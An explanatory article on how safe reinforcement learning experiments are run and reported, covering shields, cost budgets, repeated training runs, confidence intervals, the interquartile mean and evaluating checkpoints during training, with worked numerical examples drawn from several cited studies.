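# Reporting safe reinforcement learning results: repeated runs, evaluation without exploration, and minimum-to-maximum ranges

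## How a safe reinforcement learning experiment is run and plotted

Safe reinforcement learning is a field of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error but must avoid certain outcomes while learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the actions that produced the highest rewards. This makes safety difficult because the program has to make mistakes in order to learn from them. For example, a penalty for crashing a drone has no effect on learning until the drone has crashed.

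Safe reinforcement learning experiments track how much reward the program earns and how often it does what it must not do. Chance plays a large part in training, so researchers repeat it from scratch several times. They often test the program at intervals, and they plot the results as an average line inside a shaded band. They average the data a good deal before plotting it, and what the band means depends on what they averaged first.

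### Agents, episodes and returns

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain the basic terms with a drone that delivers packages. The *agent* is the program that steers the drone. The *environment* is what the agent acts on, here the wind, the buildings and other aircraft. They divide the city into a grid. The drone's *state* is the cell it occupies, and its *actions* are north, east, south and west. Because of the wind, the action "north" in one cell beside a building takes the drone north with probability $p$ and into the building with probability $1-p$. A model with states, actions and fixed probabilities like these is a Markov decision process (MDP).

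A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state ("in this cell, fly east"), or sometimes probabilities to several actions. An *episode* is one attempt from a starting state to an end, such as a single delivery flight. The *return* is the reward summed over an episode. Many papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

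Discounting can change the return a great deal. In a grid where the agent loses 0.5 per step and gains 100 at the goal, reaching the goal on step 20 gives an undiscounted return of $100 - 20 \times 0.5 = 90$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the goal reward shrinks to about 13.5 and the return for the same route is about 9.1.

*Exploration* is randomness that makes the agent try actions it does not currently rate best. In the common ε-greedy scheme, the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the one it rates best. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) sets ε to 0.05, so the agent picks a random action in one step out of twenty on average. When ε is 0, the agent always takes the action it rates best, which is called the *greedy policy*.

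A *safety violation* is an event that the safety specification forbids, such as the drone entering a cell with a building in it. Brorholt and colleagues write the specification as a set of safe states, and an episode counts as safe only if the agent never leaves that set.

### Budgets and prohibitions

"Safe" can mean two rather different things in this literature. In much of it the designer sets a budget. The environment charges a *cost* for unsafe behaviour, say 1 for every step inside a hazard zone, and the *cost budget* $d$ limits the expected total per episode. An MDP with such a limit is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and the agent's task is

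$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{return}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{total cost}] \le d .$$

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robots, uses this formulation because it is the most common one. It sets $d$ to 25 and counts a policy as safe when its average cost over test episodes is below 25.

A limit on average cost can allow occasional episodes with very high cost. Suppose one robot incurs a cost of 20 in every episode, while another incurs nothing in nine episodes out of ten and 200 in the tenth. Both average 20, so both satisfy a limit of 25 on average cost. A chance constraint instead limits how often the cost may exceed some level. If at most 5% of episodes may have a cost above 25, only the first robot passes. Both robots would fail a rule that no episode may incur any cost. Tomilin and colleagues mention chance constraints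 and constraints that must hold almost surely or at every step, but they tested only constraints on expected cost.

The other meaning of "safe" is that something must never happen, whatever the average. For example, the drone must never hit a building. Researchers often enforce such prohibitions with a *shield*, which blocks actions judged too risky before the agent can take them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed constructing a shield automatically from a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "this never happens". A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, while a post-shield replaces the agent's choice if it is unsafe. If wind could push the drone into a building when it flies north from its current cell, a pre-shield removes "north" from the list.

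Könighofer and colleagues treat the environment as an opponent to get an absolute guarantee. Their algorithm starts from the unsafe states and works backwards, adding every state from which the environment could force a violation no matter what the agent does. When there are no more states to add, the shield permits only actions that keep the agent outside this set. The guarantee holds relative to the model, so the shield offers no protection against a building missing from the model.

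Absolute guarantees are often out of reach, since a strong enough gust can always occur. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, introduced a version that tolerates a little risk. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s'),$$

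where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of landing in state $s'$, and $p_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy could achieve from there. The shield permits the action if its risk is at most a threshold $\delta$. If "north" leads into a building with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a cell from which the drone can always keep clear, its risk is 0.1, so a threshold of 0.05 blocks it and a threshold of 0.2 lets it through. Where no action passes, the shield falls back to the least risky ones.

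The threshold applies to each decision separately, so the total risk can exceed the limit in the specification. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with a row of states in which action A is harmless and action B leads to disaster with probability 0.1. The specification allows a total risk of 0.1 over four steps. The shield permits B at every step because the agent could still play A from then on, but an agent that plays B four times reaches disaster with probability $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$. A stricter shield would avoid this but block more actions. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that no shield for probabilistic safety can both guarantee the specification and leave every agent that already satisfies it unrestricted. Some violations are therefore to be expected under a probabilistic shield, even when it works as designed.

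How far ahead the shield looks also affects the results. Brorholt and colleagues built an environment called crossroads to illustrate deferred risk. The agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps, and the more rewarding road is the dangerous one. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the final policies had a 40.1% chance of an unsafe episode, the same as with no shield. With a lookahead of 100 steps, that chance fell to 0.0%, and the average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

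### Twenty-four slippery gridworlds

Computing a shield normally requires a model of the environment in advance. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler and colleagues (2022) tried instead to learn the model from the agent's experience. Their experiment is a good example of the reporting style described above.

The experiment used 24 gridworlds, in three shapes with eight sizes each. The agent moves from cell to cell towards a goal and has to avoid pits. The floor is slippery, so the agent sometimes ends up in a cell other than the one it was heading for. The reward is 100 for reaching the goal, −100 for falling into a pit, and −0.5 for every step.

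These rewards discourage falling but don't forbid it. If an episode ends at the goal or in a pit, falling in at the last moment is 200 points worse than arriving. A shortcut that saves 20 steps saves 10 points. An agent that maximises undiscounted return will therefore take the shortcut as long as it adds less than about 5 percentage points to the chance of falling ($0.05 \times 200 = 10$). Brorholt and colleagues saw an extreme case of this trade-off in a different environment, where an agent collects rewards close to a gravity well. Despite a strong penalty for crashing, the policies trained without a shield crashed in 99.2% of episodes.

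The learner in the 2022 experiment was tabular Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one number $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, its current estimate of the return that follows from taking $a$ in $s$. After each step, with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, it corrects the entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right].$$

The term in brackets is the difference between a new estimate and the old one, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the fraction of that difference the agent corrects in each update. The greedy policy selects the action with the largest entry in each row.

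Tappler and colleagues trained this learner with and without a shield. The shielded agent starts without the model of the world needed to compute a shield, so it first explores and records what happens. An automata-learning algorithm, which infers a state machine from recorded sequences, turns the recordings into an MDP that covers only what matters for safety. The researchers use this MDP to compute how likely each action is to lead to a violation within a fixed number of steps, and the shield blocks actions that are too risky. The agent then explores further with the shield on, and the new recordings improve the model and therefore the shield.

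A full training run consisted of 30 iterations of 1,000 training episodes each. After each iteration, the researchers tested the current policy on 1,000 evaluation episodes with the exploration rate set to 0, so that random exploratory moves would not affect the results. The shielded agent kept its shield during these tests, so its scores measure the policy and shield together, not how the policy would behave without the shield.

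The whole procedure was repeated 30 times because two training runs of the same algorithm can produce quite different results. Each run has 30,000 training episodes, and the 30 runs for one version of the agent in one gridworld include 900,000 evaluation episodes. Testing both versions in all 24 gridworlds takes 1,440 runs and 43.2 million evaluation episodes. Few experiments with physical robots could include nearly that many, which is one reason small gridworlds remain popular for this kind of study.

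### The plots and the results

One kind of plot shows return against training progress, with a line for the mean over the 30 repetitions and a shaded band from the lowest repetition to the highest. The other kind shows safety violations in the same way.

Two details of the paper could mislead a reader. Its formal definitions include a discounted return, but its evaluation uses average cumulative reward. In the 20-step example above, that is the difference between 9.1 and 90. The running text also describes the violation plots as covering violations throughout training, but according to the captions they cover only the evaluated policies. If the captions are right, which would fit the evaluation procedure, the plots leave out every fall in the 1,000 training episodes between tests. This is a substantial omission for a method whose stated aim is to prevent violations during exploration.

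As the agents saw more of their gridworlds, the learned models improved, and the shields computed from them prevented many violations. But in the largest zigzag gridworld, the band for violations stayed wide as training went on. Some repetitions there produced policies with far more violations than others, despite using the same world, algorithm and amount of training. The mean line alone does not show this variation. It matters to anyone who plans to train an agent once and then use it, because they will get the result of a single run rather than the average of thirty.

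### Four levels of data

The numbers behind such a plot form a hierarchy. An algorithm produces *runs*, each a complete training from scratch with its own *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices. A run produces *checkpoints*, the policies frozen for testing at successive points of training. A checkpoint is tested on *episodes*. For one version of the agent in one of the 24 gridworlds, the levels look like this:

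| Level | How many | What the plot shows of it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 1 | One line with its band |
| Run | 30 | The mean over runs, the lowest and the highest |
| Checkpoint | 30 per run | Every one, in order of training |
| Episode | 1,000 per checkpoint | Only the total or average |

In symbols, let $X_{r,c,e}$ be the return of evaluation episode $e$, played by checkpoint $c$ of run $r$. The first step is to average over episodes:

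$$\bar{X}_{r,c} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{e=1}^{1000} X_{r,c,e} .$$

This leaves 30 average returns at each checkpoint, one per run. The plotted line is their mean, $\frac{1}{30}\sum_r \bar{X}_{r,c}$, and the band extends from $\min_r \bar{X}_{r,c}$ to $\max_r \bar{X}_{r,c}$. The same steps apply to violations, using the number of violations over the 1,000 episodes instead of the average return.

Each run's episodes are averaged before the minimum is taken across runs, so the lower edge of the return band is the *average* result of the worst run at that checkpoint, and single episodes can be far worse. Suppose a policy reaches the goal in 20 steps in 900 of its 1,000 episodes, for a return of 90 each, and falls into a pit on the twentieth step in the other 100, for a return of −110 each. Its average return is $0.9 \times 90 - 0.1 \times 110 = 70$. Another policy always reaches the goal by a roundabout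 route of 60 steps, for a return of $100 - 60 \times 0.5 = 70$. The two policies occupy the same point in the return plot and differ only in the violation plot, which shows 100 falls for the first and none for the second.

Averaging over 1,000 episodes gives a fairly good estimate of a given policy's average performance. It doesn't show how another training run would turn out, because all the episodes come from the same frozen policy. If Tappler and colleagues had trained once and tested that run on 30,000 episodes per checkpoint, they would have had just as many evaluation episodes but no minimum-to-maximum band.

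Other researchers treat the levels differently, though their figures can look similar. Brorholt and colleagues repeated each configuration 100 times and drew a ribbon of one standard deviation around the mean, which does not generally reach the extreme runs. Their safety curves show cumulative violations during training, so they never fall. They tested the final policy separately, estimating its reward from 1,000 episodes but calculating its probability of an unsafe episode exactly from the true model, which removes sampling noise at the episode level. Könighofer and colleagues also plotted cumulative training violations, averaged over five runs. Tomilin and colleagues based their main comparison on the final policy alone, using 128 evaluation episodes for each of ten seeds. Their error bars show 95% confidence intervals for the mean.

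## Averaging over repeated training runs

One training run is not enough to evaluate an algorithm, because runs of the same code can produce very different results. Researchers usually summarise several runs with a mean, which works well when the results scatter evenly around a typical value. The mean is a poor summary when most runs succeed and a few fail outright, which happens often in reinforcement learning and matters a great deal for safety.

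### Why identical code gives different agents

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare the causes of differences between runs to nature and nurture. A neural network starts with random weights, so two agents can differ before either takes a step. Their experiences then differ because of chance in the environment and their own exploratory moves. Tappler and colleagues used a table instead of a neural network in their gridworlds. If every table starts with the same entries, all the differences between runs come from the slippery floor and the exploratory moves.

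Small differences between runs can grow because the agent produces its own training data. Suppose two agents try the same shortcut past a pit. One slips and falls in on its first attempt, lowers its estimate for that route, and mostly goes around afterwards. The other gets past safely several times and keeps using the shortcut. After a few thousand episodes, the two agents have seen different parts of the gridworld, and their policies may differ permanently.

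Neural networks add further randomness. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the random batches of past experience that a network learns from, and calculations on graphics processors that can give slightly different results each time. Fixing the seed does not always prevent these differences, because a graphics processor may change the order of the additions in a long sum, and rounding makes the result depend slightly on that order. For this reason, *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), a study of language models trained by reinforcement learning, varies the low-level arithmetic while holding the seed fixed.

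In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) tested whether unlucky starting weights explain bad runs, using simulated robots that learn from camera images. For each of five tasks, they made ten combinations of starting weights and initial experience, and started two runs from each combination. The scores of the paired runs showed very little correlation, which suggests that the starting conditions did not decide the outcome.

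On some tasks, most of the variation came from runs that failed early and never recovered. In those runs, the network's raw outputs had grown so large that the function squeezing them into the permitted range was almost flat, which left hardly any learning signal. Rescaling an inner layer of the network, together with other fixes, cut the average standard deviation across 21 tasks by more than a factor of three. However, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that similar rescaling narrowed the differences between runs for PPO, a widely used algorithm, but had little effect for another algorithm, SAC.

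### When the mean describes no agent

In Mountain Car, a classic exercise, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to gain speed. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents on it with DQN, a version of Q-learning that replaces the table with a neural network. The mean return at the end of training was about −425, but the most common return was about −450, and some agents reached about −250. If seven in eight agents had a return of −450 and the rest had −250, the mean would be −425 even though no agent had that return.

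Tanaka and Mahmood ran PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks and recorded the average return over each whole run. Some of the distributions were roughly bell-shaped, others were lopsided, and others had two separate peaks. A standard normality test found a significant departure from a bell curve in about 68% of them. In a task where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, about 30% of the PPO runs failed and had returns near 0.

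Reporting a standard deviation with the mean doesn't help much here. Suppose 70% of runs earn 800 and 30% earn 0. The mean is 560 and the standard deviation is about 367, so a band of one standard deviation runs from 193 to 927. It excludes every failed run and includes returns above 800, which no run achieved. If the successful runs all earn the same positive score and the failed runs all earn 0, the band excludes the failures whenever fewer than half of the runs fail. Tanaka and Mahmood saw the band exclude the failed group in their pendulum results.

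Violation counts can be even more lopsided than returns. Suppose the final policies from 30 training runs are each tested on 1,000 episodes. Twenty-nine never fall into a pit, and one falls 300 times. One run produced every fall, but the mean of 10 falls per 1,000 episodes suggests a small risk common to all the agents. An engineer would want to find out what went wrong in that run, not make every agent slightly more cautious.

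Averaging can also change the shape of a learning curve. If each run jumps from failure to success at a different point in training, the mean curve climbs gradually, although no agent learned gradually. When Patterson and colleagues plotted only the median run out of 50 on Mountain Car, its performance varied considerably more from step to step than the mean curve did.

### Failures that ten runs miss

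So far the failed runs were at least in the data. A small experiment may contain none of them. In PuddleWorld, where an agent has to reach a goal without wading through puddles, Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN runs performed very badly while the rest did well. The chance that ten independent runs include no failure is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60 .$$

An experimenter with ten runs will therefore miss the problem more often than not. When that happens, the experimenter overestimates the average and underestimates the variation. The ten results agree closely, so the algorithm looks reliable.

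For this example, Patterson and colleagues judged about 20 runs sufficient to capture the high variation and 30 sufficient to estimate the average accurately. Those numbers seem too low if the aim is to observe a failure. If each run has a 5% chance of failing, 20 runs will include no failures 36% of the time, and 30 runs will include none 21% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 59 runs.

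Many studies use far fewer runs. *SoK* (2026), a review of 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity, found that 38 of them did not discuss repeated training runs or variance. If training fails in one run out of twenty on average, a single run has a 95% chance of missing the failure.

### Confidence intervals for the mean

Researchers often put a 95% confidence interval around the mean to express how far it might be from the mean over all possible runs. The method should produce an interval containing that true mean in 95% of experiments. The interval narrows as runs are added, so it is not a description of how much agents differ. In the example with returns of 0 and 800, thousands of runs would shrink the interval to a sliver around 560, a return that no agent earns. (A tolerance interval, which aims to cover a stated share of all runs, does not shrink away like this.)

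The traditional interval uses Student's t-distribution. If $M_1, \dots, M_n$ are the results of $n$ runs, $\bar{M}$ is their mean and $s$ their standard deviation, the interval is

$$\bar{M} \pm t_n \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(M_i - \bar{M})^2 .$$

The multiplier $t_n$ accounts for the uncertainty in $s$. For 95% confidence, it is 4.303 with three runs, 2.262 with ten and 1.962 with a thousand. Three runs with average returns of 60, 70 and 80 have $s = 10$, which gives an interval of 70 ± 25. Ten runs with the same mean and standard deviation would give 70 ± 7.

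The formula assumes that results follow roughly a bell curve. Suppose instead that a successful gridworld run averages about 90, give or take 2, while one run in twenty learns to fall into a pit every time and averages −110. The true mean is $0.95 \times 90 - 0.05 \times 110 = 80$. In the 60% of ten-run experiments without a failure, the interval is about 90 ± 1.4, well above the true mean. With one failure among the ten, it becomes 70 ± 45, which contains the true mean but is too wide to be very useful. The supposed 95% interval contains the true mean only about 40% of the time.

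The bootstrap avoids the bell-curve assumption. The experimenter draws $n$ results at random from the $n$ observed ones, putting each back before drawing the next, and calculates their mean. After repeating this perhaps 10,000 times, the experimenter discards the lowest 2.5% and highest 2.5% of the means, and the interval is the range of those that remain. Patterson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap as the default, but advise researchers to look at the distribution of their results first.

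The bootstrap has a different weakness, which is that its intervals are too narrow when there are few runs. With the earlier returns of 60, 70 and 80, the chance of drawing 60 three times is 1 in 27, or 3.7%. This is more than 2.5%, so the 95% interval extends down to 60, and by the same argument up to 80. It can't extend further, because no average of observed results lies outside their range. With three runs, a 95% bootstrap interval is therefore the range from the worst run to the best. If results are symmetric around the true mean, all three runs land on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the true mean in only 75% of experiments.

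Resampling can't reveal failures that never occurred in the original runs. If all ten runs succeed with nearly the same score, every resampled set also consists of successes, and the interval is tiny. Treating success as a yes-or-no outcome works better in this case. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses the bootstrap for average returns over 50 seeds, but uses a Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, for the chance that a new run reaches the second phase of a task in most evaluation episodes. When all 50 runs do so, the interval is 92.9% to 100%. For ten successes out of ten, the same formula gives 72% to 100%, which does not rule out a 5% failure rate.

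Confidence intervals that make few assumptions about the distribution can be valid but impractical. In PuddleWorld, Patterson and colleagues tried one based on Bernstein's inequality, which contained the true mean but was so wide that they needed as many as 1,000 runs to tell DQN from an alternative algorithm, compared with 30 for the bootstrap.

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, measured how often bootstrap intervals fail. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small environments, and treated each algorithm's average score over the environments as its true score. From these runs they drew 1,000 artificial experiments at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds, and checked whether the intervals for all eight algorithms contained the true scores.

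When every environment had equal weight, the intervals failed too often with few seeds. The paper gives the minimum as 100 seeds per algorithm and environment in its text, but 50 in a figure caption. Jordan and colleagues also tried adversarial weights, chosen so that no algorithm can come first merely because the weighting favours it. With these weights, the intervals were valid even with few seeds, but only because they were too wide to separate the algorithms. These thresholds are for aggregated scores and a joint test of eight algorithms, so they aren't a rule for the mean return in one gridworld, but they are a good reason to distrust a bootstrap interval labelled 95% that comes from three or five runs.

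### Twenty seeds on a safety benchmark

The CRAX benchmark of simulated robots runs on graphics processors, which makes repeated training relatively fast. Tomilin and colleagues used this speed to find out how many seeds safe reinforcement learning needs. They trained seven safe reinforcement learning algorithms and plain PPO, which ignores costs, on eight tasks with 20 seeds per task, for a total of 1,280 runs.

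They measured the half-width of the 95% confidence interval, the number after the "±", as a percentage of the mean. Averaged over tasks, algorithms, and both reward and cost, it was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With three seeds, the methods' confidence bands overlapped for most of training, so the order of the methods was unclear. They considered the gains beyond five seeds small on most tasks and used ten for their main results.

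Whether five seeds are enough depends on the task and on how close a method's mean cost is to the benchmark's limit of 25. If the mean cost were 22 with a half-width of 22%, the interval would run from about 17 to 27, which leaves open whether the method meets the limit. If the mean cost were 5, the same percentage would keep the whole interval far below the limit. The average half-width also covers very different tasks. With ten seeds, the half-width was only about 5% on the two easiest tasks but around 30% on three others. Even with 20 seeds, it was still about 30% on the hardest tasks, which Tomilin and colleagues attribute to agents that occasionally fail to learn a useful policy.

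On two tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 showed more variation. For three runs from a bell-shaped distribution, the sample standard deviation is less than half the true one about 22% of the time. The large multiplier in the t interval compensates for this over many experiments, but an experimenter cannot tell from three results alone that they are unusually close together.

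### Why the run is the unit

A researcher with 30 runs and 1,000 evaluation episodes per run has 30,000 returns. Putting all 30,000 into the formula for the standard error would be a serious mistake, because if one run's policy is unusually bad, all 1,000 of its returns reflect it.

Suppose the return in episode $e$ of run $r$ is

$$X_{r,e} = \mu + A_r + E_{r,e},$$

where $\mu$ is the true mean over all possible runs, $A_r$ is how much better or worse run $r$ is than that, and $E_{r,e}$ is the luck of one episode. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of $A_r$ between runs and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of $E_{r,e}$ between episodes of the same run. With $n$ independent runs and $m$ independent episodes each, the variance of the overall mean is

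$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{nm} .$$

Adding more episodes to the same runs reduces $\sigma^2/(nm)$ towards zero but does not change $\tau^2/n$.

Suppose $\tau = 20$ and $\sigma = 60$, so single episodes vary three times as much as runs do. With 30 runs of 1,000 episodes, the variance is $400/30 + 3600/30000 = 13.33 + 0.12 = 13.45$, and the standard error is its square root, about 3.7. Treating all 30,000 episodes as independent gives $\sqrt{(400 + 3600)/30000} \approx 0.37$, which is ten times too small. For estimating the mean over runs, the 30,000 episodes contain about as much information as 300 independent ones.

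The formula also helps in deciding what to spend computing time on:

| Training runs | Evaluation episodes per run | Evaluation episodes in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 6.3 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 3.8 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 3.7 |
| 300 | 100 | 30,000 | 1.2 |

With 30 runs, testing each on 1,000 episodes instead of 100 barely improves the estimate of the mean return. Thirty runs tested on 10 episodes each give a better estimate than ten runs tested on 3,000. Testing on many episodes can still be worthwhile for measuring safety, because a policy that falls once in 500 episodes will probably not fall in 100.

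Pooling episodes from different runs can greatly understate the uncertainty in a violation rate. In the imaginary experiment with one bad run, there were 300 falls in 30,000 episodes, a rate of 1%. If the episodes were independent, the standard error of that rate would be 0.06 percentage points. The standard error calculated from the 30 runs is 1 percentage point, about 17 times larger, because all the falls happened in one run.

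To get the right standard error, a researcher can average each run's episodes first and then apply the usual formula $s/\sqrt{n}$ to the $n$ run averages. The variation between those averages already includes the leftover noise from the episodes. Separating the two components takes one more step, which *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) describes for AI agents that improve through an evolutionary process. First, calculate the variance among repeated evaluations within each run, and average it over runs to estimate $\sigma^2$. Then take the variance of the run averages and subtract the part due to evaluation noise:

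$$\hat{\tau}^2 = s_{\text{run averages}}^2 - \frac{\hat{\sigma}^2}{m} .$$

The result can be negative if the run averages differ less than expected from evaluation noise alone. The study sets $\hat{\tau}$ to 0 in these cases, which occurred for 9 of 117 configurations.

The number of episodes needed per run depends on the ratio of $\sigma^2$ to $\tau^2$. Bjorck and colleagues evaluated each run on ten episodes and found the resulting noise small compared with the differences between runs. In the example above, ten episodes would give a $\sigma^2/m$ of 360, which is not small compared with a $\tau^2$ of 400.

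Some researchers now state the unit explicitly. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* treats the retraining run as the unit for variation between runs and never counts different prompts or responses as separate training runs. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* likewise computes its bootstrap intervals by resampling the 50 seeds. Resampling individual episodes from the whole pool would repeat the mistake behind the 0.37.

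### Averages that leave runs out

When a few extreme runs distort the mean, researchers can exclude them by rule. In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues recommended the *interquartile mean* (IQM), which drops the lowest and highest quarters of results and averages the rest. It has become popular in benchmarks with many tasks. According to *Generalizing soft actor-critic algorithms to discrete action spaces* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues pooled the runs from all games before trimming and considered the method easy to apply with 3 to 10 runs per task.

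The case for the IQM is strongest in collections such as the Atari video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses it because a few runs with unusually high scores can inflate the mean over games. Patterson and colleagues are generally wary of the IQM but agree that it makes sense there. Some games, like Pong, are nearly trivial and others, like Montezuma's Revenge, are nearly impossible without prior knowledge, and both kinds can hide the differences researchers want to see.

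Researchers have since used the IQM within single environments, where the runs it drops are repetitions of the same task. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to nine seeds in each of four environments. It drops a quarter of the runs, rounded down, from each end, so it excludes the two worst and the two best and averages the other five. With 30 runs, the same rule would drop seven from each end.

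Seven runs out of 30 can therefore fail completely without affecting the IQM. Suppose 23 policies never fall into a pit and the other seven each fall in 300 of their 1,000 evaluation episodes. The mean is 70 falls per 1,000 episodes, but the IQM is 0. Reporting only the IQM would hide that nearly a quarter of the trained agents are dangerous.

Patterson and colleagues object to the IQM because dropping the worst agents hides a real shortcoming of the algorithm. They saw rare catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tested. In Lunar Lander, some agents flew off into the distance and collected huge negative rewards until the time limit. In Cliff World, some got stuck in a corner in every episode, and a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately. They note that researchers who study rats in mazes often exclude very poor performers, but those researchers can point to genes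 known to cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement learning researchers have no comparable justification. The work of Bjorck and colleagues also supports keeping failed runs, since they were able to reduce the number of failures because they examined them.

Pooling over tasks doesn't remove the problem. In a benchmark with eight equally large tasks, a quarter of all runs is two tasks' worth, so the IQM could ignore the two tasks on which a method does worst. In *SUN* (2026), a study of exploration methods, one version of the proposed method collapsed on some seeds in the two hardest mazes. It ranked second by IQM but fifth by the median of the same measure, which counted those seeds. *SUN* treats this as an argument for the IQM because it aims to report typical performance. Jordan and colleagues chose the mean because they wanted to identify algorithms that work reliably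 on every problem, which requires including the worst results, and safety research nearly always has the same aim.

Researchers can also leave out failed runs openly. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with safeguards that convert every unsafe action into a safe one. They used ten seeds per configuration, averaged the return over only the runs that converged within the allowed training time, and reported how many did not. In a task that involves running a household's battery and heat pump, PPO had a mean return of −2,739 over eight runs without a safeguard and −2,293 over seven runs with one called boundary projection. The safeguard seems to have improved the return and made failure slightly more common, though with so few runs neither difference is reliable. Three failures in ten are compatible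 with a true failure rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%.

The same study trained another algorithm, SHAC, to balance a pendulum. Its average return was −8 both without a safeguard and with boundary projection, so the average did not show that the number of stuck runs rose from one to two with the safeguard. That increase is weak evidence by itself, but Walter and colleagues offer an explanation. The pendulum agent controls a single number, and when the safeguard replaces an unsafe value with the nearest safe one, the learning algorithm gets no signal about which way to change the value. The runs that converged also took longer with the safeguard, about 23,400 training steps on average instead of 12,800.

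An average over successful runs is useful in practice because it estimates how well the agent will perform if training succeeds. A developer who can recognise a failed run before using the agent can train again. With a 30% failure rate, getting a successful run takes about 1.4 attempts on average. The safeguards of Walter and colleagues are meant to keep even a stuck agent within its safety limits, so a failed attempt mainly wastes time. Without such safeguards, an agent that trains on a physical robot may cause damage before anyone discards the run.

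## Evaluating intermediate policies during training

A training run produces thousands of different policies, and researchers learn little about the others by testing only the last one. They learn more from a learning curve, which plots scores at successive checkpoints. Its shape depends on the agent, but also on how often researchers test, how long each test lasts and where its episodes start. Researchers are also tempted to report the curve's highest point, which is usually partly due to luck.

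### The evaluation loop

After a fixed amount of training, the program makes a frozen copy of the policy. It runs this copy for evaluation episodes in a separate instance of the environment, usually with exploration switched off. The program records the returns and violations, discards the rest of the data, and resumes training where it stopped.

The frozen copy has to include everything that affects the agent's actions. In tabular Q-learning, that is the table. In *NFQ2.0*, Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) trained a neural network to swing up and balance a pole on a motorised cart. Their program recalculated the scaling of the network's inputs every ten episodes during the first half of training. Anyone who saved only the network's weights and later combined them with newer scaling would test a policy that never existed during training.

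In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, both the shield and the agent's Q-table change between iterations. If the agent falls into fewer pits at the next checkpoint, the cause may be a better shield, a better Q-table or both.

Evaluation should not affect training. That gridworld experiment had as many evaluation episodes as training episodes, so adding the evaluation recordings would have doubled the shield's data, but the horizontal axis of the learning curve would not have counted the extra episodes. Evaluation can also affect training if both use the same random number generator, because each evaluation episode uses up numbers that training would otherwise have received. Evaluating more often then changes the training run. A separate generator for evaluation avoids this.

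Researchers can also save the checkpoints and test them later, as Langlois and Everitt (2021) did in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, a study of agents whose actions a supervisor can override. They tested each saved policy for 10,000 steps in a separate run, always with random seed 0. Using the same seed makes checkpoints easier to compare, because policies that act alike encounter the same random events. But if those events happen to be favorable, they can raise the scores of all the checkpoints.

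Evaluating policies on a physical machine adds to its operating time because training and evaluation share the same hardware. Lange and colleagues trained for 500 episodes of up to 400 steps and ran one evaluation episode of the same length after each. A full run took about 166 minutes of operation for training and the same again for evaluation. Testing poor policies can also be expensive because they can crash the machine. For agents that learn from stored data, Lange and colleagues suggest first monitoring the network's cost estimates. The lowest and average estimates move apart once the network has learned that some sequence of actions leads to the goal, so physical tests can wait until then.

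### Intervals and axes

A long interval between tests can hide a temporary failure. If tests are 1,000 training episodes apart and the policy fails for 300 episodes at a random point, there is only a 30% chance that a test falls within the failure. If none does, the plot joins the good scores on either side with a straight line. Regular intervals can also misrepresent a policy that alternates between safe and unsafe after every update, because testing after every second update finds either only safe policies or only unsafe ones.

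Short tests often miss rare violations. When computing time is limited, occasional long tests are better for measuring these violations, while frequent short tests make it easier to find out when something went wrong.

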